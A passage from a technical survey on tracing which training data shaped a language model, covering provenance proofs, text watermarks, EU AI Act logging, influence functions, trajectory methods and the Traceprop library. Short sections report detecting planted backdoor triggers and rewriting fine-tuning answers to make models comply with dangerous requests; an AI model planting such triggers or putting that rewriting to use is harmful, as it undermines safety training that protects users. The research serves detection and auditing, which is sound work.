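*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed dataset. Auditors can then choose a function and request its result. In principle, that function could check whether the dataset contains a particular user's conversation without exposing anyone else's.

Liang and colleagues save time by not proving the training. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. The proof takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training was. An auditor could use a user's conversation as the text, and an unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorized it. But the proof can't confirm a training log, because different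 training runs can lead to the same loss.

### Marking text before training

Most users will never get access to a log or a proof. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for people who can only send prompts to the finished model. These people mark their documents before anyone trains on them and later check whether the model has learned the marks.

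A mark is a sequence of invisible characters scattered between the words, so the visible text stays the same. It has two parts, a cue and a reply. Some passages contain most of the cue, and others contain the end of the cue followed by the reply. To test the model, the owner sends it a prompt containing the cue. If the model learned the mark, it may produce the reply.

The test also needs to rule out coincidence. A trusted third party generates a set of random marks. The owner picks one at random, registers the choice and puts the mark in the documents. The owner later tests all the marks. If the model never saw the documents, the chosen mark is no more likely than the others to score highest, so with 100 marks the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

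The researchers fine-tuned adapters for two language models of about 7 billion weights on 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, of which 40 or 60 carried a mark. The test detected 29 of 30 marks. The models never produced the reply for an unused mark in more than 100,000 attempts.

With only a few marked documents, the models almost never produced the reply. Reliable detection took about 30, so marking one conversation would not be enough. Developers who fine-tune a model on example dialogues also often compute the loss only on the responses, in which case the model would never learn to produce a mark hidden in the user's message. Li and colleagues don't claim that their test works for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer who knows about the marks can also strip out the invisible characters. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a developer didn't train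 on the documents, though a positive one is strong evidence that it did.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, mainly of how a system operates. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, or monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

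None of these articles specifically requires a record of which interactions entered training. A high-risk system's operating log might include a conversation and an update that counts as a substantial modification, but the articles don't require an entry linking the two. Six months may also be too short, since an interaction remains part of a model's history for as long as developers keep building on its weights. Many assistants aren't covered, because the high-risk category includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary help with writing or code.

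The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

Another part of the Act does cover training data. Li and colleagues note that it requires AI providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used. Users could learn from a summary that a company trains on conversations, but not whether it used theirs.

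## Influence functions and other estimates of what an example changed

Even a log that outsiders can check doesn't show how much any one interaction mattered. The leave-one-out effect measures this exactly, and a formula can express it for a single output.

Let θ stand for the weights after training on all the data, and θ₋z for the weights after training without example z. Let L(q, θ) be the loss on a query q, such as an odd answer that a user complained about. The effect of leaving out z is

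L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ)

If this is positive, the answer is less likely without z, so z helped to produce it.

Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes how newly trained models would differ on average without example z from how one specific model would differ. The second question requires keeping the same starting weights and data order. A user who complains about one checkpoint is asking about that specific model, so the right comparison is a replay of its training with only z removed.

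### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics. Instead of removing z, they change its importance in the training loss by a tiny amount and calculate how fast the trained weights respond:

1. Training on n examples finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss. At that point the average gradient is zero.
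2. Add a small extra amount ε of z's loss. At the new lowest point, the average gradient plus ε∇L(z, θ) is zero, where ∇ stands for the gradient.
3. Differentiate that equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. This gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves as the weights move.
4. Solve for the response: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
5. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
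6. Multiply by the query's gradient to get the change in its loss:

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The two gradients measure how sensitive the loss on the query and the loss on the training example are to each weight. H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. In directions where the training loss is nearly flat, the other examples constrain the weights only weakly, so removing z moves them further.

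The derivation assumes that the loss can be differentiated twice and is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. It also assumes that removing one example is a small enough change for a straight-line estimate.

The one-weight model shows why the last assumption matters. If it trains on a (input 1, desired output 2) and b (input 2, desired output 2) together until the loss stops falling, the weight settles at 1.2. At that weight, the gradient is −0.8 for a and 0.8 for b, and the Hessian is 2.5.

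For a, the formula predicts a change of ½ × (1/2.5) × (−0.8) = −0.16. Retraining gives a weight of 1, a change of −0.2. For b, the formula predicts +0.16, but retraining gives a weight of 2, a change of +0.8. The estimate for b is one-fifth of the actual change because b supplies four-fifths of the curvature, and the formula still includes that curvature after b is removed. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 500 copies of each interaction, removing one copy of b changes the weight by 0.0003205, and the formula predicts 0.00032.

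Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the predicted effects of removing each image closely matched the effects measured by retraining. They also tested the formula on a small neural network, but after removing each image they continued training from the finished weights, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

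Influence can be estimated without building the Hessian, which is impractically large for a model with millions of weights. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes, and repeating this gives a good approximation of the inverse Hessian times the query's gradient. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and one dot product with that result.

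### What the formula estimates when its assumptions fail

At least two of these assumptions fail for language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and the loss isn't bowl-shaped, so H may have no inverse. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that leaves out any negative curvature, and the damping constant λ ensures that an inverse exists. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the modified formula measures. They called it the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the weights respond to ε when they minimize

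(1/n) Σ D(new outputs, old outputs) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² + ε L(z, θ)

Here θₛ is the weights at which training stopped. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs on each training example have moved. For a loss of half the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. When ε is negative, the last term pushes the model to do worse on z, while the first two keep its other outputs and its weights close to where they were.

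*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the modified formula as the exact influence on a different object, not an approximation of the original one. The formula measures how the finished model would shift if nudged away from z, which can differ considerably from what would have happened without z.

In the earlier two-step run, training stopped at a weight of 0.52, far from the lowest point. With no damping, the modified formula predicts that removing a would lower the weight by 0.296 and removing b would lower it by 0.384. In replays, the decreases are 0.12 and 0.32. The formula uses only the data and the final weight, so it gives the same estimates for any run on the same data that ends at 0.52.

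### TracIn, EK-FAC, TRAK and LoGra

Several well-known methods also compare a training example's gradient with the query's. They differ mainly in how they treat curvature and how they save space:

- **TracIn**, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores curvature. It multiplies the two gradients at several checkpoints, scales each product by the learning rate and adds the results.
- **EK-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices, then corrects its size in each direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used it to apply influence functions to large language models.
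- **TRAK**, from 2023, compresses every gradient with a random projection, which turns a long list of numbers into a short one while roughly preserving the products between lists. It averages over several trained models or checkpoints.
- **LoGra** compresses gradients while the software is still computing them. It exploits the structure of a network's linear layers, so it never has to build the full-size gradient.

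The compressed copies in TRAK and LoGra are gradient sketches, which a developer can store and compare with later queries.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the influence calculation. They briefly train the model toward and away from its own output, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most. This avoids computing a gradient for every training example. In a very small test of four queries, removing their top-ranked examples and retraining raised the loss more than removing those chosen by three other methods.

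### Following one example through later steps

Trajectory methods use the whole recorded run, including the order of the data. Hara and colleagues derived the basic version in 2019 for plain gradient descent, which is the update rule used in the one-weight model.

Suppose z entered training at step s. Leaving it out of that step shifts the weights by δ = ηₛ∇L(z, θₛ), where ηₛ is the learning rate at that step. The next step then starts from different weights, so its gradient also changes, by about H times δ. After that step, the shift is (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. Each later step multiplies the shift by another factor of this kind, using the curvature of its own mini-batch. If training ends with weights θ_T, the estimated effect on the query's loss is

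ηₛ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θₛ)

In the one-weight model, leaving out interaction a shifts the weight by 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 at the first step. The second step uses interaction b, whose curvature is 2² = 4, so it multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The result is −0.12, which matches a replay exactly. Leaving out b shifts the weight by 0.1 × (−3.2) = −0.32, and no later step changes that shift. The estimates are exact because the loss is quadratic and each interaction appears only once.

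The effect of removing an example from a mini-batch also depends on whether the average is recomputed over the remaining examples. In the earlier case of two users who submitted the same correction, removing one and averaging over the other leaves the update unchanged. Trajectory methods usually subtract the example's share without increasing the weight of the others, so removing either correction halves the update, from 0.2 to 0.1. Both results are correct for the comparison they make, so a developer who reports an influence score should specify which comparison it uses.

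### Adding AdamW

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares. It moves each weight by the learning rate times m/√v, with a small constant added to √v to avoid dividing by zero.

An example's gradient therefore reaches the weights gradually. With a typical setting, only a tenth of it enters m at its own step.

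Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, carry the effect of a removal through the weights and both averages at once. Let δθ, δm, δv and δg be the shifts in the weights, the two averages and the mini-batch gradient. At each later step:

- δg = H · δθ
- new δm = β₁ · δm + (1 − β₁) · δg
- new δv = β₂ · δv + 2(1 − β₂) · g · δg
- new δθ = (1 − ηω) · δθ − η(D · new δm − S · new δv)

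The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ω sets how fast the weights shrink. D and S come from differentiating m/√v with respect to m and v. At the step where z is left out, δθ is still zero and δg is the negative of z's share of the mini-batch gradient. These formulas omit Adam's correction for starting both averages at zero.

The formulas use a straight-line approximation at every step, and the errors can build up. Tracking three quantities instead of one also triples the working memory and computation. For language models, Deng and colleagues approximated the curvature from the gradients, tracked only small random subsets of the weights, and averaged the results of ten such calculations.

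### Contribution, influence and group effect

The trained weight in the two-step run was 0.2a + 0.4b − 0.08ab, the polynomial derived by carrying provenance tokens through training. It separates three quantities that people easily confuse:

| Quantity | a | b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution: how far the interaction's own step moved the weight | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Influence: how much the weight falls if only that interaction is missing | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.44, by addition |
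| Group effect: how much the weight falls if both are missing | – | – | 0.52 |

The contribution of a is larger than its influence because b partly makes up for its absence.

If b is missing too, nothing makes up for a. Removing b causes a loss of 0.32, and then removing a adds 0.2 rather than the 0.12 it would if b were present, for a total of 0.52. Adding the two influences predicts a loss of only 0.44 because each is calculated with the other interaction still there to compensate. More precise influence scores wouldn't help, since 0.12 and 0.32 are already exact.

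The contributions add up to the right total here only because a and b are the entire training set. The contribution of 0.2 for a overstates the effect of removing only a.

A single user's interactions also form a group. Fifty copies of one correction may have a large influence together, even if each has almost none alone.

### How closely the estimates match retraining

Deng and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining. For each language model, they randomly chose 50 training examples, left each one out of a single step and repeated the rest of the run. They then compared the estimated and measured effects using a rank correlation, where 1 means the two sets have the same order and 0 means no relationship.

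| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Modeling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Modeling the right optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much, because larger steps make the linear approximation less accurate. For a small image network at a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation was only 0.09 even when the estimates accounted for AdamW. The estimates were also better for examples used near the end of training, when fewer steps remained for errors to build up.

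These tests are narrower than a full leave-one-out test. The GPT-2 run made three passes over the training data, but the comparison left each example out of only one step. The Llama run used 512 examples in mini-batches of eight, or 64 steps. Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, the method that Cursor uses for Composer.

A formula predicts which estimates of an example's effect have the largest errors, without retraining. On two small image networks, its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the ranking of actual errors. An engineer could use it to decide which estimates to check with a replay.

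Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC calculates the derivative without the approximations that other methods make. It gives each training example an importance of 1 and calculates exactly how the query's loss would respond to a small change in each importance. It works backward from the final checkpoint. At each step, it reloads the weights, optimizer state and mini-batch, calculates how that step's examples affected the query's loss, and passes the remaining sensitivity to the previous step. One backward pass scores every training example for one query.

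To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom used the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrained each model without various random subsets of its training data and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image network and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The best existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image network and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

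MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removed share grew toward 20%, as expected of a linear estimate. The effect of removing a random subset may also be easier to predict than that of removing one user's history, where many interactions can be similar and compensate for one another's absence.

Explaining one answer with MAGIC takes about three to five times as long as training the model on the same hardware, and explaining ten answers takes ten times as long as explaining one. TRAK and EK-FAC need much more compute for the first query but little extra for later ones. However, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one backward pass gives MAGIC's prediction for removing any subset of the training data.

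### Where exact derivatives stop working

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a full run of 30,518 steps, the sensitivity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, more than standard 32-bit numbers can hold. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

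The researchers then limited the growth, which gave every example a usable number. But in two runs with 12 retrained models each, the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22, neither distinguishable from chance.

Short stretches of training worked much better. For a model with 152 million weights, the researchers scored four 100-step windows, starting from saved checkpoints. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. With a smaller model, the LDS fell to about zero when they lengthened the window to 400 steps, though they also changed the mini-batch size.

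Short windows suit personalized updates, which are often brief rounds of training from a known checkpoint. The fine-tuning stages in Paula and colleagues' experiment had only about 31 steps. But their mini-batches had 16 examples, while the windows that worked best for Lee and colleagues' smaller model used mini-batches of 512. In one test with mini-batches of 64, the LDS was only 0.08, so a short update doesn't guarantee a reliable score.

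Individual scores also depended heavily on the training run. When the researchers changed the random seed, mini-batch size or optimizer but kept the same data, the new ranking of examples had almost no correlation with the old one (at most 0.09). This variation isn't an error if a complaint is about a specific checkpoint, but it makes a single ranking poor evidence about which interactions are harmful in general.

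Groups were more consistent. Worked examples, which showed each arithmetic problem step by step, appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of examples. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. An auditor who added up the individual scores would have missed this effect, because the worked examples' average score was close to zero.

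### Whether the top-ranked examples are relevant

Many people use attribution to find a few training examples to read, not to predict a loss. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether those examples are relevant to the model's behavior. They trained one language model on text that included a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, and another on text that didn't. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, then counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the pattern or fact.

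For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top-ranked sentences had the right pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the share never exceeded 35%. K-FAC, a simpler method related to EK-FAC, was the most consistent, and comparing gradients without curvature was the weakest.

Some apparent misses could still be useful evidence. "The boy hurt his knee," for example, lacks the reflexive pronoun but may help a model learn how pronouns match nouns. For facts, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences in one test mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. A developer investigating a wrong answer could easily read such sentences instead of the one the model learned the mistake from.

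The ranking of training examples also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five kinds of task. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Methods from different families mostly produced unrelated rankings. Even within the gradient family, adjusting for curvature could change the full ranking almost completely.

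Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within the gradient family they usually could, even though the methods ranked documents differently. But the test is easy to pass because it fits each query separately and allows a negative relationship, so two methods that put documents in opposite orders would also pass. Opposite orders are a serious disagreement for someone who wants to know whether an interaction helped or harmed.

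Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer who denies that users' ratings caused a problem could try several methods and publish the most favorable result. Requiring the developer to name the method before seeing the scores would make this harder.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

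If influence scores are accurate, acting on them should change the model in the predicted direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models of 1 to 7 billion weights. They used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples most helped or harmed a model's ability to decline unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5% of the data by deleting the examples, doubling their importance, or keeping the questions but rewriting the answers.

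Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. Rewritten answers that declined the question made the models decline more often, and those that attempted it made them decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are better, the unmodified model scored 0.841. The modified models scored as follows:

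| Change | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Upweighting | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewriting to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewriting to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

According to the influence scores, upweighting the "helpful" examples should have made the model safer, but it lowered the safety score. Deleting random examples did more damage than deleting the "helpful" ones. However, rewriting the "helpful" examples to comply with dangerous requests roughly halved the safety score, a much larger drop than rewriting random examples caused.

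The scores therefore identified examples where new answers could change the model a great deal, even though the original answers had little measurable effect. Other examples may have taught the same behavior and made up for the deleted ones. The success of rewriting doesn't validate the influence estimates, because rewriting adds new information instead of removing old information.

Deleting training examples can reduce a behavior that comes from a large, distinctive part of the data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples contained flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Filtering out the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced this behavior on all four datasets.

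Kowal and colleagues took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions. At that rate, scoring a million interactions would take more than 13 days, while Cursor's training cycle takes five hours. A simpler method took 57 seconds and often worked about as well. It measures how strongly each example activates a pattern inside the model associated with the behavior. Scoring a million interactions this way would still take almost 16 hours.

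### Provenance and attribution compared

Trajectory attribution requires provenance because it is calculated from the mini-batches, their order, the learning rates and the optimizer's state. If the log lists the wrong examples for a step, the scores will also be wrong.

An auditor with the log and checkpoints can repeat an attribution calculation to confirm that the developer followed the stated method. To check whether the estimates are accurate, the auditor also has to choose some interactions or groups of interactions at random, replay the training without them and compare the results with the predictions. The replays should use the same model, learning rate and length of training as the disputed update, because accuracy in one setting is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

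| | Provenance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which interactions entered which training steps, and how? | How much would an output change without a certain interaction? |
| Exactness | Exact about use if the log is complete and accurate; exact about effects only in simple models or with a replay | An estimate; its rank correlation with retraining has ranged from about 0 to 0.99 |
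| Treatment of groups | Lists every member; polynomials also include joint effects, but only for simple models | Usually adds up individual scores, which misses joint effects |
| Cost | A small record per interaction and step, plus saved checkpoints; a replay costs up to a full training run | At least one gradient per training example for most methods; three to five training runs per query for MAGIC |
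| What an auditor can verify | That nobody altered the log, and that the recorded steps lead to the checkpoint | That the developer followed the stated method; accuracy only by retraining on a sample |

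## Storing sources and gradients together, and what it costs

Developers usually keep provenance and attribution in separate tools. MLflow and similar trackers record which dataset produced a model but don't compute influence scores. TRAK and EK-FAC compute those scores for training examples but don't record which file each example came from. An investigator who wants both has to match the scores to the provenance records afterward, and usually has to run the training data through the model again to get the gradients.

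Traceprop, a Python library, is the most direct attempt so far to join the two. Its first preprint, *Traceprop* (2026), came out in May with the goal of identifying which rows in which source files, through which preprocessing steps, most influenced a prediction. In September, Nautival (2026) described in *Traceprop* a version for language models with LoRA adapters that collects everything during training.

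### Keeping what training throws away

Training already computes most of what attribution needs. The backward pass, the stage that calculates gradients, works out how each example in a mini-batch affects the loss, but only the combined gradient reaches the optimizer. Traceprop keeps a compressed record of each example in five steps:

1. It attaches hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer runs, to the adapter's layers. One hook saves the layer's inputs, called activations. Another saves the output gradients, which show how fast the loss would rise if each of the layer's outputs increased.
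2. It combines the two to rebuild each example's gradient.
3. It compresses that gradient into a sketch.
4. It adds to running totals that describe the curvature of the loss.
5. It labels the sketch with the example's source file.

The second step takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and an interaction is two text tokens long. For each token, every output gradient is multiplied by every input:

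| Text token | Inputs | Output gradients | Products, one row per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (0.5, 2) and (−1, −2) |

The sum is the interaction's gradient for the layer's four weights. Nautival compared gradients rebuilt this way with gradients computed one example at a time, and their directions matched to six decimal places.

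In the third step, Traceprop avoids building the full table of products by first multiplying the inputs and the output gradients by small random matrices. This shrinks each list to 8 numbers in the main experiments, so the products form an 8-by-8 table and each layer needs 64 numbers, whatever its size. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced this two-sided compression as LoGra in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, along with a software package called LogIX. They calculated that compressing the gradient of a model with 8 billion weights to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128 TB matrix if done in one piece, but only about 1 GB of matrices if the two sides are compressed separately.

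Attribution compares gradients by multiplying them. The product of two sketches is an unbiased estimate of the product of the full gradients, meaning it is right on average over the random choice of matrices, though any single choice gives some error.

In the fourth step, Traceprop multiplies the compressed inputs by each other, does the same with the compressed output gradients, and adds the results to two 8-by-8 tables per layer. These tables hold K-FAC statistics, which older tools often collect in a separate pass over the data. The tables store totals for the whole training run, so they don't grow with each interaction.

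### Asking a question later

Suppose a user complains about an answer. The developer computes the gradient of the loss on that answer, compresses it with the same random matrices, adjusts it and the stored sketches for curvature, and multiplies it by each of them. In the documentation for Traceprop, each result has a source name, a row number and an influence score. With invented numbers, the top of the list might look like this:

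| Source | Row | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| ratings_april | 204 | 0.31 |
| ratings_april | 201 | 0.22 |
| edits_march | 77 | 0.19 |

One more command retrieves the preprocessing steps behind a row, and another sums the scores by source. The first two columns record provenance and the third records attribution, so an error in the score doesn't make the source wrong.

Traceprop can identify a single interaction only with its recorder for LoRA adapters. For other models, its general recorder stores the average gradient of each mini-batch, so the interactions within a batch can't be distinguished. Traceprop stores no sketch of an interaction that a filter discards, because that interaction never reaches a backward pass. It would therefore have missed the discarded tool calls behind Composer's problem at Cursor, and a developer would still need the fuller log of filters and consent.

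### Added training time

Nautival timed LoRA fine-tuning with and without recording on an A100 graphics processor. The comparison was with LogIX, modified to record during training as well:

| Model | Traceprop | LogIX, best setting | LogIX, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 2.6% | 10.7% | 147.9% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 11.3% | 27.0% | Not run |

LogIX's default setting is slow because it makes an extra pass over the data to choose its compression matrices. Its best setting picks them at random, as Traceprop does. Collecting curvature accounted for about two-thirds of Traceprop's 2.6% overhead. A simpler version of Traceprop that recorded only the last block of layers, without curvature, added 0.3% to 1.1% on four models.

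Traceprop's advantage over LogIX shrank from about four times to about two and a half times on the larger model. The two tests used different number formats, so they don't show how overhead grows with model size. Nautival found that on a model with 6.9 billion weights, the recording code spent about 45 milliseconds per step on the CPU and 14 on the GPU. Grouping similar layers made that code 1.42 times as fast in isolation but barely changed the total time. The runs were short, at 200 steps of eight examples with 128 tokens each. An interaction with a coding agent can be far longer.

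Cheney and colleagues call this eager provenance. The lazy alternative is to compute gradients only after a complaint. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed the lazy approach on four H200 GPUs. At their rates, scoring a million 512-token passages with EK-FAC would take about 3.3 hours for a model with 7 billion weights and about 50 hours for one with 110 billion. If the larger model had a new checkpoint every five hours, as Composer does, the scores would arrive about ten checkpoints later.

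### Good scores on a small model, noise on a pretrained one

Measuring the linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes hundreds of retraining runs, which Nautival could do only for a small language model trained from scratch. On that model, Traceprop scored 0.641 and LogIX's best setting scored 0.639, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the curvature adjustment, Traceprop scored 0.586. No uncompressed version of this comparison is available, but a one-piece random projection scored 0.597, so compressing on both sides reduced accuracy only slightly.

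Nautival then fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained model, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. Traceprop scored 0.070, LogIX 0.065 and random guessing −0.014. Because retraining was noisy, even a perfect method would score only about 0.17 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The experiment therefore could not distinguish the methods from one another.

Personalized updates are much more like this second test. They start from a model that already has most of the skills it needs and adjust it slightly. If an assistant already writes polite emails, leaving out a user's fortieth correction about tone would make almost no difference. Nautival similarly explains that a pretrained model relies on what it has already learned and barely depends on any single fine-tuning example.

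In another test on GPT-2, Nautival compared gradients recorded during fine-tuning with gradients computed from the finished model. With the same TRAK-style adjustment, the recorded gradients scored 0.174 and the later ones 0.097. The gap was too small to establish that recording during training is better, but there was no sign that it is worse. When Nautival froze GPT-2 and trained only a final linear layer, where the gradient formula is exact, the score rose to 0.47. The signal can therefore still be detected in some cases when training starts from a pretrained model.

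Liu and colleagues found much stronger signals in pretrained models by measuring something narrower. They trained each model on 512 short passages from Wikipedia for 16 steps, then replayed the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. Every replay used the same starting weights and repeatable arithmetic, with random dropout switched off, so that very small effects would be measurable. On GPT-2, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects depended heavily on how much of the training run a method used:

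| Method | Correlation with replay | Time for 64 queries |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW-aware trajectory method, all weights | 0.845 | 1,137 seconds |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | 1,265 seconds |
| AdamW-aware method, 8,192 weights per layer in each sample | 0.762 | 28 seconds |
| AdamW-aware method, 512 weights per layer in each sample | 0.680 | 10 seconds |
| TrackStar, which stores compressed gradients | 0.523 | 34 seconds |

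With 8,192 weights per layer, the AdamW-aware method from Deng and colleagues also reached 0.639 on a model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.633 on one with 7 billion. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning leaves something to trace. But they come from laboratory tests that updated all the weights on plain text, and the records were far larger than Traceprop's. The method averages ten samples, so even the smaller setting uses 5,120 numbers per layer, or about 20 KB at 32 bits each.

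### Backdoors, wrong labels and source tables

Nautival also checked whether influence scores could find bad training data. In one test, some training examples had wrong labels, and each method ranked the examples by suspicion. The measure was the chance that a mislabeled example would rank above a correct one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Ranking by | Score |
|---|---|
| Influence of each example on itself | 0.795 |
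| Size of the gradient | 0.795 |
| Influence on itself, adjusted with TRAK | 0.781 |
| Loss | 0.705 |
| Random order | 0.486 |

The first two scores are identical because multiplying a gradient by itself gives the square of its size, so both methods produce the same ranking. Influence scores did not improve on gradient size, which training already produces.

The other test used a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in the input. Comparing the model's internal states on different examples found the planted examples better than any influence method did. Nautival left out the figures because the run failed one of its own checks, so the test is weak evidence of how much better the comparison is. Still, a developer who suspects that someone has been planting a trigger phrase in feedback has good reason to try the comparison first, since it takes less compute.

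Adding up scores by source worked better. Nautival used financial and criminal-justice datasets in which different columns came from different source tables, and tested how often the method ranked the right table first. The baseline looked only at how sensitive the prediction was to each table's columns and ignored the training examples:

| Dataset | Traceprop | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (repeat offending) | 0.630 | 0.466 |
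| Home Credit (loan defaults) | 0.567 | 0.524 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.481 | 0.503 |

The first three improvements are statistically significant, but the difference on Bank Marketing isn't. Nautival notes that the first three datasets combine several real sources, while Bank Marketing is a single table that was split up for the test. In a personalized model, the sources would be users or sets of conversations instead of columns, and this test doesn't show that the method could pick out the right user.

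### Storage for a million interactions

A full gradient for the adapter described earlier is as large as the adapter itself, or 8.4 MB at 16 bits per number, so storing one for each of a million interactions would take 8.4 TB. With Composer's five-hour cycle and a million interactions each time, that would be about 40 TB a day. Sketches are roughly 500 to 4,000 times smaller:

| Stored per interaction | Size | For a million interactions | Largest error guaranteed by Nautival's bound |
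|---|---|---|---|
| Full adapter gradient | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB | No sketching error |
| One-piece sketch, 4,096 numbers | 16 KB | 16 GB | 0.23 |
| Two-sided sketches for 34 layers, 64 numbers each | 8.7 KB | 8.7 GB | No bound derived |
| One-piece sketch, 512 numbers | 2 KB | 2 GB | No guarantee |

The sketches in the table use 32-bit numbers. The third row matches the setup that added 2.6% to training time, and the 2 KB sketch is from the simpler version that recorded only the last block.

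The last column comes from a standard result about random projections. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that the product of any two lies between −1 and 1. Let n be the number of examples, k the number of values in each sketch, and ε the largest error in any product. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, all pairs of examples stay within ε if

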